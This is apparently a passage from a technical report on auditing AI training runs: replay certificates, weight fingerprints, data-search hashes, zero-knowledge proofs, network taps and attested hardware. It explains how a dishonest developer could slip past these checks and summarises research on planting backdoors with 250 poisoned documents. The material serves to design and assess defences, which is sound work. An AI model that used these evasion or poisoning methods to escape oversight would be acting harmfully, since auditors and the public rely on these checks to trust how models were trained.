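Neither project's rollout checks cover what happens inside the training cluster. Workers received new weights after each round and had to trust that those weights came from training on the accepted rollouts. Templar Research calls grail's whole training loop public and verifiable, and an outsider with the rollouts, the full-precision weights and the optimiser's state could try to re-run an update. But the validators did not re-run updates, so they would not have noticed if the developer had added its own rollouts to a batch.

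## Training Witnesses and proof that data was left out

To rule out extra data in a batch, an auditor needs evidence about every training step, including the many that are impractical to re-run. Liu and Sharma built Training Witnesses, a system that runs alongside training and produces this evidence as a certificate, which they call a witness. These witnesses are unrelated to the outside witnesses that sign the roots of public logs. An auditor can use the certificate to check that the developer trained on a given text, or that it left the text out.

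The motive came from academic research, where readers of machine learning papers can rarely afford to repeat the training. They have to trust that a model did not score well simply because its training data contained the test.

Without a training record, evidence that data was left out has to come from the model's behaviour. *Detecting Non-Membership in LLM Training Data via Rank Correlations* (Shetty, Haque and colleagues, 2026) compares the suspect model with a reference model that has never seen the documents. If neither model has trained on the documents, the two usually rank them similarly by how hard they are to predict. Training on the documents makes the rankings less similar. For one small model and a set of Wikipedia articles, the correlation between the two rankings was 0.84 before the model trained on the articles and 0.25 afterwards. The method works with as few as 100 documents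 and needs only token probabilities, but it tests a dataset as a whole, so it could not show that a single exam problem was left out. Shetty and colleagues also point out that an ordinary test's failure to detect use is not evidence that the developer left the data out.

### The record of one training step

The certificate starts with hashes of the initial weights and of the program that performs one update. A second program on the developer's machines, the prover, then adds a record for each step:

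1. Before the update, it records short fingerprints of the weights, the optimiser's state (mainly running averages of past gradients) and the batch of data.
2. After the update, it records fingerprints of the new weights and the new state.
3. It hashes these values together with the previous record and a one-time number, and converts the result into a number between 0 and 1. If the number is 0.01 or less, the prover checks the step.
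4. To check a step, it runs the update program again on the same inputs. It compares the fingerprint of the resulting weights, the whole optimiser state and one randomly chosen weight with the originals.
5. If the developer wants to release a checkpoint, the prover adds a full hash of the weights and a few sampled values.

The developer has to commit to the result of a step before it learns whether the prover will check that step, because the draw that decides which steps are checked depends on the result.

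Each record also contains the hash of the record before it, a signature, and the public key for the next signature. The prover uses each signing key once and derives the next key from a hash of the old one, so someone who stole the current key could not use it to re-sign earlier records.

The fingerprints after one step must match those before the next, as with the checkpoint hashes in the CartPole log. The auditor also computes the released model's fingerprint and looks for it in the certificate.

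The auditor does not re-run any training, because the prover has already done so. Reading the certificate takes one processor core and a constant amount of memory, however long the run was.

### The odds of checking a bad step

Suppose the prover checks each step with probability p, and k steps are bad, meaning that the declared update on the declared batch does not give the recorded result. If a check always exposes a bad step, the chance of finding at least one is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ:

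| Bad steps | Chance of detection, checking 1% of steps | Checking 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 5% |
| 5 | 5% | 23% |
| 100 | 63% | 99.4% |
| 250 | 92% | over 99.9% |
| 460 | 99% | over 99.9% |

If a verifier checks a random 1% of training steps, the chance of finding at least one of a hundred bad steps is about the same in a run of a million steps as in a run of a thousand, but the verifier must check 10,000 steps instead of 10.

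A small number of poisoned documents can plant a backdoor in a language model. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the data. Each poisoned document contained some ordinary text, a trigger phrase and a string of random tokens, to teach the model to write gibberish after the trigger. A hundred documents were too few, but 250 were enough at every model size, although the largest models read more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training data of the 13-billion-weight models.

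An auditor who looks for a suspicious percentage of undeclared data will therefore miss a backdoor in a large model. Random checks of training steps do better because the chance of catching the developer depends on the number of bad steps. If the 250 documents fall in 250 different steps, checking a random 1% of steps catches the developer 92% of the time.

The developer could pack the documents into fewer steps. In a separate experiment, Souly and colleagues varied the share of poison in a batch from 10% to 50% and found that models needed more poisoned documents when the share was higher. They suspect that a model has to go through a certain number of updates to learn the behaviour, but they did not establish a minimum. If five steps were enough, checking 1% of steps would miss all of them 95% of the time. To have a 95% chance of catching at least one, the prover would have to check 45%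 of the steps.

An auditor might save time by focusing checks on suspicious steps. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) tested this on fine-tuning runs in *ReplayAudit*, ranking steps by sudden changes in the loss and by the size of the update. On a model with 1.5 billion weights, focused checks cut the audit time by 49% and 67% in two tests with altered learning rates. When the developer had skipped updates instead, the ranking missed them and the audit took 38% longer than with purely random checks. In all these tests, the researchers chose the number of checks based on where they knew the bad steps were, which a real auditor could not do.

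### What the weight fingerprint adds

Replays check the updates, but a developer could compute every update honestly and still alter the weights between updates. The developer therefore has to record the weights at every step, and hashing all of them can be slow. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) reports hashing the full state of a model with 1.61 billion weights after every step. The hashing took about six seconds per step and cut training speed on six machines by 22%.

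Liu and Sharma compress the weights before hashing them. They multiply each row of a weight matrix by a fixed set of random, mutually perpendicular vectors of length 1, and hash only the products. Take a row of four weights, (2, 4, 1, 3), and a single vector, (½, ½, ½, ½). The product is 1 + 2 + ½ + 1½ = 5. If the developer raises the first weight to 3, the product becomes 5.5 and the hash changes. To bring the product back to 5, the developer has to change another weight, for example by lowering the 4 to 3. With l random vectors, a change that leaves every product the same must alter at least l + 1 weights in the row. A change to fewer weights would have to satisfy l equations with at most l unknowns, and for random vectors the only solution is no change.

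A hidden change therefore has to affect more weights, so comparing one random weight is more likely to find it, but the guarantee is still weak. Suppose there are 1% as many vectors as weights in a row, and the developer makes the smallest possible hidden change to every row. About 1% of the weights then differ, so a replay finds the change only 1% of the time. If 1% of steps are checked, the chance of detection is 1 in 10,000 per bad step, instead of the 1 in 100 used in the table above. If the developer changes only one row, the chance is even smaller.

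Ordinary training on undeclared data is much easier to catch because it also changes the optimiser's running averages, which the replay compares in full. The odds in the table therefore apply.

Liu and Sharma also tested whether a developer could do anything useful with hidden changes. They tried to change the output of a 100-million-weight model on one set of texts while keeping its output on the training texts the same. They restricted the changes to directions that the fingerprint does not measure. The fingerprint still differed detectably for every altered model they reported. This is encouraging, but they tried only a few attacks of one kind on a small model. In principle, 20 vectors constrain a row of 2,000 weights in only 20 directions, which leaves an attacker 1,980 to use. Rounding errors may have made the changes they tested detectable, in which case a more careful attacker could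 succeed.

### Searching for a text

To let an auditor search for a passage anywhere in the training data, the prover records a hash of every run of L consecutive tokens, where the configuration fixes L. For tokens d₁ to d_L, with a fixed base a and a large prime p, the hash is

d₁aᴸ⁻¹ + d₂aᴸ⁻² + … + d_L (mod p).

For example, if L = 3, a = 10 and the prime is a small one, 97, the tokens 4, 2, 7, 5 contain two runs of three. The first gives 427, which leaves a remainder of 39 when divided by 97, and the second gives 275, which leaves 81. An auditor who wants to know whether an exam problem was in the training data computes the problem's hashes the same way and looks for them in the certificate.

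What the auditor can confirm depends on what the developer discloses:

| Disclosed | The training data was as declared | The test data was absent |
|---|---|---|
| Weights, training data and method | yes | yes |
| Weights only | no | yes |
| Access through an online service only | no | no |

An auditor with only the weights has no declared training data to compare with the certificate, but still has the exam. If the auditor can only use the model through an online service, it has no weights to match to the certificate.

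The hashes, as Liu and Sharma define them, protect the training data poorly, which is a problem for a developer that chooses the weights-only case to keep its data private. If someone multiplies one hash by a and subtracts the result from the next hash, all the tokens cancel except the one that left the window and the one that entered it. In the example, 275 − 10 × 427 = −3,995, which equals 5 − 4 × 1,000. The models in the tests had a vocabulary of 100,288 tokens, so a computer could quickly try every possible value for the token that left and see which ones give a valid token that entered. With a prime of about 60 bits, only one value would almost always work. Anyone with the full certificate, a and p could therefore probably reconstruct the training text.

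Liu and Sharma's public website stores the hashes in a Bloom filter, a compact index that can check whether an item is present but does not keep the order. Visitors to the site therefore could not carry out the reconstruction, but its operator could, because it receives the full certificate. Adding a secret key to the hash would prevent the reconstruction, but the auditor would then need the key holder's help with every search.

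Exact matching also misses paraphrases. If a problem mentions a train that leaves at 9:00 and the developer changes the time to 10:00, every run of tokens that includes the time gets a new hash. A few such edits, each less than L tokens from the next, would remove every match. Translation would do the same. The search also cannot find texts shorter than L tokens.

Fully open data does not remove this difficulty. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) describes a search of 8.3 TiB of public training data for documents that a model was not supposed to have seen. The search found 156 documents with a verbatim overlap of at least 40 words, but the researchers acknowledge that it may have missed shorter or heavily paraphrased overlaps. A search of the certificate can likewise show that a particular wording was absent, but not that the model never practised the problem.

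### Cost and detection in tests

Liu and Sharma tested the system on language models with 100 million to 2.02 billion weights. When they checked 1% of steps, training the largest model, which they split across two GPUs, took at most 19% longer and used at most 11% more memory. The measurements covered 100 million tokens of training. A full run at this size would need about 40 billion tokens, by the rule of thumb of 20 tokens per weight that Souly and colleagues used.

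Much of the extra time is spent copying the optimiser's state out of the GPU, in case the prover has to replay the step. The developer could copy it less often and have the prover replay several steps to reach the one it needs. If copying the state takes as long as replaying a step, and 1% of steps are checked, copying about once every 14 steps takes the least time overall.

In other tests, Liu and Sharma secretly replaced, added or removed training sequences. The detection rates closely matched their theory and approached 100% for the amounts of data that earlier research had found sufficient to poison a model. This was also true of added data, which the memorisation tests of Choi and colleagues detect poorly. However, Liu and Sharma spread the tampering evenly over the run, so their results do not show how well the system would catch a developer who concentrated it in a few steps. The system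 slowed training far less than a scheme by Madrigal-Cianci and Chordia, which saves the full state of the model for later replays.

### Trusting the prover

All of these guarantees depend on the prover, which runs on the computers of the developer under suspicion. The prover holds the signing keys, makes the random draws and performs the replays. The proof also assumes that the prover's sealed core prevents anyone from swapping the weights between steps, because the fingerprint alone does not rule out a swap.

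In the formal version of the system, a cryptographic proof shows that the prover ran correctly. The working version instead uses white-box cryptography for speed, which scrambles a program so that even someone watching it run should be unable to extract its keys or alter its behaviour. A developer who broke this protection could predict which steps would be checked and cheat only on the others, or sign a certificate for a run that never took place. The prover also runs in the same Python process as the developer's code. It checks its own functions for tampering, but Liu and Sharma describe this protection as best-effort.

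As a security test, they gave the software to an AI model, Kimi K3, and told it to produce a valid certificate for a model trained on undeclared data. It had not succeeded after eight hours. They did not commission a full professional audit and do not claim that the seal is completely secure. A large developer could spend months on the same task, so the test is weak evidence of how long the seal would last.

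The developer could also start again whenever a check landed on a bad step. To prevent this, the auditor registers a one-time number for each run and treats an aborted run as a failure. Liu and Sharma say a developer would need about 100 full runs to escape every check, but the formula above gives a much lower figure when few steps are bad. With 100 bad steps, a run escapes every check 37% of the time, so the developer would need fewer than three runs on average. The auditor therefore has to count aborted runs as failures, which is hard on honest developers because long runs often crash. The OPEN-1B run lasted 29.5 days, including 1.7 days lost to failures and other engineering problems.

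An auditor can avoid trusting the prover by doing the replays itself. In ReplayAudit, the developer seals its log before anyone draws the steps to check. The auditor then replays those steps on a separate machine. On a model with 7 billion weights, a random draw of ten steps included one with a false report, and the audit rejected it. But the auditor has to see the data and weights for every step it replays, and needs the same type of hardware and software as the developer.

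Donaghy and colleagues go further and publish the data, the code, a checkpoint for every 100 steps and a hash for every step. They use Verde's fixed order of operations, so anyone can re-run a step on an ordinary computer and get exactly the same result. Many volunteers can divide the run between them. The training cost about five times as much as it would have with optimised standard software, and the developer gave up all privacy. Secure hardware could in principle replace the scrambled program and keep the data private.

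### Training outside the record

The certificate covers only training after the recorded start, so a developer could train on an exam for a week before switching on the prover. Liu and Sharma give the auditor the initial weights and assume that inspection would reveal any large amount of hidden information. That assumption is reasonable for random initial weights, which the auditor could regenerate from a seed, but not for a pretrained model, because nobody can tell what a model was trained on by looking at a billion weights. As in proof-of-learning, the developer would need a separate certificate for pretraining, and the final weights from pretraining would have to match the initial weights of the next stage.

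The update program could also contain hidden data, stored as a long list of constants. The prover therefore measures the size of the compiled program, and the proof assumes an upper limit on it. The limit would have to be tight, because 500 exam problems of 200 tokens each take up only about 0.2 MB.

Liu and Sharma limit the system to the training process and leave other workflows to future work. The system accepts any update that depends only on the weights, the optimiser's state and the batch. It could therefore probably certify a reinforcement learning update if the batch included the rollouts and their rewards. The certificate would then cover use and completeness, but not origin, because the prover does not check where the rollouts came from.

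Searches are also less useful for generated experience, because an auditor can only search for text it already has. It could search for exam problems, which appear in the prompts. But if it suspected that an agent had practised deceiving customers in a simulated shop, it would have no copy of those conversations to hash. The developer would have to prove something about the content of rollouts the auditor has never seen.

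## Zero-knowledge proofs of a training run

With a zero-knowledge proof, a developer can convince an auditor that a statement about rollouts is true without showing the rollouts. In principle, a developer could prove a statement about a whole training run, such as that the released weights came from running a declared program on committed data. Such proofs exist for small models and for single training steps of larger ones. Researchers disagree about whether they can become practical for the largest models. The most detailed proposal reduces the work by checking only a small sample of the computation.

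### A proof about eight rewards

Suppose a developer has committed to the rewards of eight rollouts. It tells the auditor that two are 1 and the other six are 0, but it doesn't want to reveal which two are 1.

Salted hashes are no use here, because the developer can only open them or leave them closed. It needs Pedersen commitments, which Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, use to commit to a model's weights. The commitment to a reward m is

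C = m·G + r·K,

where G and K are fixed public elements of a mathematical group and r is a random number that works like a salt. If the developer adds s·K to C, for a new random number s, it gets a commitment that looks unrelated but contains the same reward.

The proof consists of repeated rounds:

1. The developer shuffles the eight commitments, adds fresh randomness to each one and sends the new list.
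2. The auditor flips a coin.
3. If the coin lands heads, the developer opens the new list and the auditor counts the ones. If it lands tails, the developer reveals the shuffle and the added randomness, and the auditor checks that the new list is the old one in disguise.

An honest developer passes every round, a property called completeness. Soundness means that a false statement almost never passes. Suppose the original list has three ones, which makes the statement false. An accurate shuffle also has three ones and fails on heads, while a list with only two ones is not an accurate shuffle and fails on tails. The developer therefore fails each round at least half the time, and its chance of passing 20 rounds is below one in a million.

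The proof is also zero-knowledge. In each round, the auditor sees either two ones and six zeros in random order or a random shuffle of closed commitments. The auditor could have produced either one itself if it had known the result of the coin flip in advance, so it learns nothing about which rollouts succeeded.

The developer can replace the auditor's coin flips with bits from a hash of the messages so far, which makes the proof a file that anyone can check. However, a cheating developer can then retry in private until it gets flips that let it pass. With 20 rounds, that would take about a million attempts, so a proof of this kind needs around 128 rounds to be safe.

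### Why training is expensive to prove

A proof of training has to cover far more numbers than eight rewards. Most of the computation in training is matrix multiplication, and each entry of a matrix product is a long sum. Many proof systems check such sums with a method called sumcheck.

Suppose the developer has committed to the numbers 3, 1, 4 and 2 and claims that they add up to 10. It finds a formula, T(x, y) = 3 − 2x + y, that gives these four numbers when x and y are each 0 or 1. The two sides then proceed as follows:

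1. The developer adds up T(x, 0) and T(x, 1) and sends the result, 7 − 4x. The auditor checks that the values at x = 0 and x = 1 add up to the claimed total: 7 + 3 = 10.
2. The auditor picks a random x, say 5, where 7 − 4x equals −13. The developer sends T(5, y) = −7 + y, and the auditor checks that −7 + (−6) = −13.
3. The auditor picks a random y, say 8, where −7 + y equals 1. The developer uses its commitment to prove that T(5, 8) really is 1.

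If the developer had claimed a total of 11, it would have had to send a false line in the first step. The false line and the true one cross at most once, so at a random x they almost certainly differ. That leaves the developer with another false claim to defend, which the last step exposes. Both sides calculate with whole numbers that wrap around at a huge prime, about 2²⁵⁵ in Liang and colleagues' system, so a random x is extremely unlikely to land where the lines cross. Each round halves the number of terms, so a sum of a billion terms takes only 30 rounds. The lines reveal something about the numbers, so zero-knowledge versions hide them with random masks.

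The auditor does little of this work, but the developer has to process every term. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) explains why this is slow. AI chips are fast at arithmetic on 8-bit and 16-bit numbers, while proof systems use numbers of 31 to 256 bits. The developer also has to commit to the weights and every intermediate result of the computation. With one common type of commitment, committing to a single table of 2²⁸ numbers and proving a statement about it took 463 seconds on a high-end server processor.

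Functions other than addition and multiplication need another method. The developer and auditor agree on a table of all valid input-output pairs, and the developer proves that every pair it used is in the table. These systems first convert the model's numbers to whole numbers on a fixed scale, which keeps the tables small and the arithmetic exact. The proof therefore covers a rounded version of the training computation, not the one the GPUs performed.

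### Proofs of complete training steps

The first practical proofs of training, by Garg and colleagues in 2023, handled only logistic regression, a simple statistical model. *zkDL* (Sun, Bai and colleagues, 2023) introduced a special proof for ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero, and combined the proofs of different layers and training steps. *Kaizen* (2024) proved full training iterations of VGG-11, an image classifier.

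VeriLoRA, which Liao, Wang and colleagues (2025) first presented as *zkLoRA*, brought these methods to language models. It covers LoRA fine-tuning, which leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small set of additional ones. Xia and colleagues also list a newer system, VFT, which combines the proofs of many fine-tuning steps into one certificate.

| System | Model | Time to prove | Extra time for commitments |
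|---|---|---|---|
| Garg and colleagues' | Logistic regression, about 1,000 weights | 600 s | 3,690 s |
| Kaizen | VGG-11, 10.1 million weights | 882 s per iteration | 218 s |
| VeriLoRA | Language models, 3 to 13 billion weights | 122–249 s per step | 156–554 s |
| VFT | Language model of unreported size | 17–31 s per step | not reported |

These systems ran on different hardware and proved different things, so the table gives only a rough idea of progress. At Kaizen's speed, proving a run of 78,000 steps, the length used to train Jia and colleagues' image classifiers, would take more than two years. Each of VeriLoRA's steps used a single training example. Proving a step took about a thousand times as long as running it, according to Xia and colleagues, although the auditor could check the proof in under four seconds.

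An unbroken chain of such proofs, like an exact rerun of the whole training, would be very strong evidence of use and completeness but would not show where the data came from. Unlike a rerun, it would not require the auditor to see the data or the weights.

The auditor would still learn how the developer trains the model. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) points out that the public program for checking a proof of training effectively contains the training procedure, which is often a trade secret.

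A proof can also compare hidden training data with someone else's hidden data. In *Verifiable Data Provenance in Machine Learning Training*, Sharma (2026) considers a bank that suspects another company of training on stolen customer records but cannot publish the records to prove it. The bank commits to its list of records. The company then proves that it trained correctly and proves whether each training item is on the list. This takes about three seconds per training step, plus 4.5 milliseconds per item for the list check, but works only for linear and logistic regression. The company also commits to its data separately for the training proof and the list check, and the protocol does not ensure that the two commitments contain the same data. Sharma calls this gap the highest priority for future work.

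### Proving a score instead of the training

*zkLLMPoT: Efficient Zero Knowledge Proof of Training for Large Language Models* proves how well a finished model scores on text chosen by the auditor. Despite the title, it does not prove that any training took place. The auditor first decides what to measure, such as how well the model predicts a text, and what range of scores is acceptable. The auditor reveals the test texts only after the developer has committed to the model's weights, so the developer cannot tune the model to them. The developer then runs the model on the texts and proves the score.

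The proving time doesn't depend on how long the training took, since the proof covers only one pass through the model. For a text of 512 tokens, Liang and colleagues give a proving time of 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. They timed individual operations on artificial inputs and added up the results, so these totals cover only the operations they tested. The commitment takes longer than the proof, about half an hour for 13 billion weights, but the developer can reuse it in later audits.

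The certificate could stop a developer from advertising a test score that its model does not reach, but it doesn't show which data produced the model. A developer could train a model on a million simulated conversations in which it deceives customers, and still prove that it scores well on the auditor's maths problems. Liang and colleagues suggest that an unusually good score on a particular text could indicate that the model memorised it, but this is only statistical evidence, and reinforcement learning leaves much fainter traces of its data than ordinary training does.

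### Committing during training and proving samples later

*Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, 2026) proposes a design for verifying the pre-training of a model as large as Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion weights. The developer records commitments throughout the run, and the auditor later demands proofs about randomly chosen parts of it.

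Before training, the developer publishes

h = H(H(specification) ‖ MerkleRoot(dataset) ‖ MerkleRoot(W₀)),

where W₀ is the set of starting weights. The specification describes one complete training step, including the layers of the model, the number formats, the order of additions, the optimiser and the seed for shuffling the data. The auditor sees only its hash, which keeps the training procedure private. The proofs still reveal the number of layers, and the auditor can estimate the model's size.

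The auditor then picks random items from the committed dataset. The developer runs one training step on them, starting from W₀, and proves that the step followed the specification. This first proof shows that the specification describes a computation the developer's machines can perform.

During training, the GPUs compute six Merkle roots for every layer at every step, covering the layer's input and output and the main values in between. A model with 126 layers produces 756 roots per step, which the developer adds to a public hash chain. The developer also keeps the weights from the last 100 steps, which take up 81 TB.

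To check a step, the auditor chooses a set of recorded values and requests the numbers at random positions in it. The developer loads the old weights, reruns the step and gives the results to a zero-knowledge virtual machine, software that runs a program and produces a proof that it ran correctly. The program checks the requested numbers against the roots and redoes only the arithmetic that produced them, not the whole training step.

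For example, suppose that one number in a layer's output comes from the inputs (2, 1) and the weights (3, −4). The program checks that:

- the inputs (2, 1) belong to the recorded layer input;
- the weights (3, −4) belong to the recorded weights;
- 2 × 3 + 1 × (−4) = 2, rounded exactly as the GPU would round it, and this 2 is in the recorded output;
- ReLU leaves the 2 unchanged, because it is positive;
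- the same 2 appears at the right place in the message to the next machine.

The auditor receives a proof of about 200 KB and never sees the numbers. Unlike the earlier systems, this one checks the arithmetic the GPU actually performed, so training must be exactly repeatable.

The auditor picks which parts of the run to check using a secret random seed. It commits to the seed before training and reveals it only after signing the end of the hash chain, so the developer cannot plan its cheating around the checks. But if the auditor can choose any step of a finished run, the developer needs the weights from every step, which would take up 81,000 TB for 100,000 steps. The developer could instead keep occasional checkpoints and recompute the rest, or the auditor could check the run in shorter windows, each with its own seed. The developer fails the audit if it cannot open a chosen value.

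### What the network observation adds

All of the commitments so far come from the developer, which could publish consistent roots for a computation unrelated to its real training run. The design therefore needs a record the developer doesn't control. Training a large model takes many machines that constantly exchange data, and the auditor installs a passive device, a network tap, on the cables between them. The tap hashes the traffic into its own Merkle tree. Any number sent between machines must then appear in both the developer's record and the tap's. The tap can also count the exchanges to show how many training steps took place.

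If the auditor cannot install taps, the machines' own network cards could do the hashing and sign the results. This would work with existing equipment, but Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues consider it weaker against a developer that can tamper with the cards' software or supply chain.

Neither version captures traffic between GPUs inside the same machine. Matching the captured traffic to the developer's records is also difficult, because the layout of the data on the cable depends on software settings and the messages often contain partial sums. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* also lists analyzing tapped traffic as an unsolved problem. The proposal relies on physical security as well as cryptography, because if the developer could bypass the tap or replace it with a fake, valid proofs might describe a run that never happened.

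### How much the samples can miss

Sampling is necessary because of rounding. In exact arithmetic, an auditor can check a whole matrix product C = A·B by comparing A·(B·v) with C·v for a random vector v, which takes far less work than redoing the multiplication. On a GPU, the two calculations round differently, so a correctly computed result would often fail this check. Checking every entry separately would take too long. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that proving every multiplication in a single training step would take 1,024 GPUs about 174 years, compared with about seven hours with sampling.

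The standard sample is 4,605 entries from each matrix product. If a fraction f of the entries is wrong, the chance that the sample misses all of them is (1 − f)⁴⁶⁰⁵. For f = 1%, this comes to 8 × 10⁻²¹, which agrees with the 10⁻²⁰ in the proposal. The protection disappears quickly as the errors become rarer:

| Share of entries that are wrong | Chance that 4,605 samples miss them all |
|---|---|
| 1% | 8 × 10⁻²¹ |
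| 0.1% | 1% |
| 0.01% | 63% |
| 0.001% | 95% |
| One entry in 33.6 million | 99.99% |

The last row corresponds to one wrong number in a layer's output for 2,048 tokens. Later layers would use that number and pass every check, since their own arithmetic would be correct. It is not yet known how much a developer could achieve with so few wrong numbers, and Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues list the question for future work.

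The auditor must also pick a false step to check. If 1% of the steps are false, a sample of 1,000 steps has a 0.004% chance of missing them all. If only one step in 100,000 is false, the same sample has a 99% chance of missing it.

A full proof of one training step costs about $14,000, so proving a thousand steps would cost $14 million. For a run of 100,000 steps, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues suggest a cheaper mix of 10,000 checks of single operations, 600 of one or several layers, and ten of whole steps. This would cost $326,000, or about 0.3% of a $100 million training budget. But by a rough count, the chance that these checks would include any particular false operation is only about 3 in 10,000.

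Random checks of the training inputs can easily detect large amounts of secretly added data. If the developer trains on α times as much data as it declared, Q checks detect the addition with probability 1 − α^(−Q). A 99% chance of detection takes two checks for a tenfold increase and 49 for a 10% increase. By the same formula, the same chance of detecting the 250 poisoned documents used to train Souly and colleagues' largest model would require about 2.9 million checks.

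### Limits that apply throughout the run

The developer can also commit in advance to limits on the training run. It might promise to use no more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, the threshold above which the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk. Each step proof then updates a running total,

F(t) = F(t − 1) + operations in step t,

and shows that F(t) is still within the limit. This adds almost nothing to the cost of the proof. Checking such a limit is also much cheaper than checking the training in general, because a developer that breaks it has to use a bigger model, more data or more steps, and each of these leaves obvious discrepancies. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate the cost at $15,000 to $25,000.

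The same method could prove that the run had no reinforcement learning phase, or that a public classifier flags less than a stated share of the training data. The second claim is about the data's content, which the other methods do least to verify. The developer would run the classifier on randomly chosen items inside the proof, and the auditor would learn only the result.

Sampling limits how strict such a promise can be. With a sample of 10,000 items, the standard statistical bound leaves a margin of about 1.5 percentage points at 99% confidence. If the classifier flagged very little of the sample, the developer could therefore prove that less than 2% of its data was of a certain kind, but not that a dataset of millions of items contained no exam problems.

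### Which figures come from measurements

Nobody has built the whole system. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues measured one important part, the overhead of making training exactly repeatable, and estimated most of the rest.

| Quantity | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Slowdown from repeatable training | 1.6–8.2% | Measured on a 7-billion-weight model with eight GPUs |
| Slowdown from hashing | 0.5–1.5% | Estimate that assumes a faster hashing program |
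| Total slowdown for Llama 3.1 405B | 2–10% | Estimate |
| Equations to prove one multiplication and addition | about 90 | Estimate, with a range of 50 to 150 |
| Equations proved per second on each GPU | about 1 million | Assumption based on general benchmarks |
| Time until a working prototype | 36 months | Estimate |

The measured slowdown was 1.6% for texts of 2,048 tokens and 8.2% for texts of 8,192, so it would probably be greater for longer texts. The test also used only one way of dividing a model among GPUs. Large runs often split individual matrix multiplications across the GPUs in a machine as well, and the settings that make this communication repeatable reduced bandwidth by 64% to 89%. The proposed remedy is custom software that does not yet exist.

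The paper lists thirteen open problems, and the riskiest is proving the backward pass, the part of training that computes the gradients. No one has produced a zero-knowledge proof of it for a full language model in the GPU's own arithmetic, even for a model with a million weights. If this is impossible, the protocol would need a new design. The 36-month timeline also depends on progress by separate groups working on cryptography, chips and training software.

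Hardware errors are another open problem. A run of this size takes about 10 million GPU-hours, and Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect 100 to 1,000 silent errors in that time, each changing a number without causing a crash. A proof would fail on these errors just as it would on a deliberate change. An auditor that rejected every failed proof would therefore sometimes punish an honest developer. But excusing isolated errors would let a dishonest developer disguise its changes as hardware errors.

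### Whether such proofs can be practical

Earlier assessments were pessimistic. Shavit judged in 2023 that zero-knowledge proofs could not efficiently handle long sequences of updates to models with billions of weights. According to Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* estimated that such proofs would multiply the cost of training by about 500,000 and reveal the model's architecture. The paper's own plan relies mainly on security features in chips, network taps, partial re-running of training and human sources such as whistleblowers.

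Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues accept these judgments for earlier proof systems but argue that a different design can avoid the problem. They estimate a slowdown of 2% to 10%, which is roughly five orders of magnitude lower.

But the two estimates describe different guarantees. The older one is for a proof of the entire computation, while the new one is for a run in which the developer commits to everything but proves very little of it. At $14,000 per step, sampled proofs for all 100,000 steps would cost $1.4 billion, or 14 times the training budget, and proofs of every multiplication would cost far more. On these figures, a complete proof of a frontier training run is still impractical, and the disagreement is about whether samples are good enough. They probably are for checking a limit on computing power, since a developer can break the limit only by doing a lot of extra work, but they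 are not good enough to rule out a backdoor.

### Extending the design to reinforcement learning

The design does not yet cover reinforcement learning, because the developer cannot commit in advance to rollouts that do not exist. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues outline an extension with five parts:

- **Sampling seeds.** The specification includes the random seed for every rollout and the settings for choosing tokens, such as the temperature. The developer therefore commits to them before training.
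- **Rollout verification.** Given the committed policy and seed, only one answer to each problem is possible. The proof shows that the stored rollout is that answer.
- **Reference model.** Some training algorithms penalise the policy for moving too far from a frozen earlier model. The specification names the commitment to that model, which is usually the checkpoint from before reinforcement learning. Otherwise, the developer could use a reference model trained on hidden data and make the policy imitate it.
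- **Rewards.** If a program assigns the rewards, for example by running tests on code, the program is part of the specification. If another trained model assigns them, that model needs its own commitment and its own proof of training.
- **Clipping.** The algorithm PPO ignores a token once its probability has already changed too much in the direction that the reward favours. With a typical limit of 20%, a token from a successful answer stops counting when its probability rises from 0.50 to 0.65, a factor of 1.3, but still counts at 0.55. The proof has to check this for each sampled token, or the developer could leave out tokens by pretending that they were over the limit.

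They recommend starting with maths and programming problems, where a fixed program can assign the rewards and no reward model is needed.

The extension would provide evidence of origin, which fingerprints of hidden states cannot, because the committed seed allows only one answer and a hand-written solution would almost certainly differ from it.

The auditor would have to check whole rollouts, because spot checks of single tokens are easy to evade. A developer could change one early token in a 1,000-token answer to steer it towards a particular solution, then let the policy write the rest with the committed seed. Every later token would be correct given the text before it, so only the changed token would fail a check. A check of 16 random tokens would find it 1.6% of the time. If the developer steered 1% of its rollouts this way, the auditor would need to check 299 complete rollouts for a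 95% chance of catching at least one.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues do not estimate how much computing this would take, but other work reports speeds for proofs of text generation. DeepProve, one of the systems in Xia and colleagues' survey, proves up to 174 tokens per minute for GPT-2, which has 124 million weights. At that speed, 299 rollouts of 1,000 tokens would take more than a day. The survey also includes a much faster system from the company Attestable, which reports 53 tokens per second for a model with 31 billion weights on a single GPU, enough to cut the time to about an hour and a half. If such speeds are also possible for the exact arithmetic used in training, proving where rollouts came from could be easier than proving the updates that followed.

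The five parts do not include the rule for discarding rollouts. The developer would have to add that rule to the specification and prove that it followed it. The five parts also leave out the environment. For an agent in a web browser or a simulated world, the developer would have to prove the environment's responses as well as the policy's actions.

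## Attested hardware and signed training pipelines

Mathematically proving every operation in a large training run takes too much computation, and proving only a sample misses small changes. Training on chips that sign a statement about which program they ran covers the whole run with less computation, but the auditor has to trust the chips.

These chips provide a trusted execution environment, which isolates a program from the rest of the machine, including the operating system and the people who run it. Cloud customers use such environments to keep their data from the company that owns the machine. *OTRO* (2026) lists Meta, Microsoft and Google among the companies building private AI services on them. A customer checks the environment by remote attestation:

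1. The chip hashes the program and its settings as it loads them. This hash is called the measurement.
2. The chip encrypts the program's memory with keys that the operator cannot obtain, and detects any tampering with that memory.
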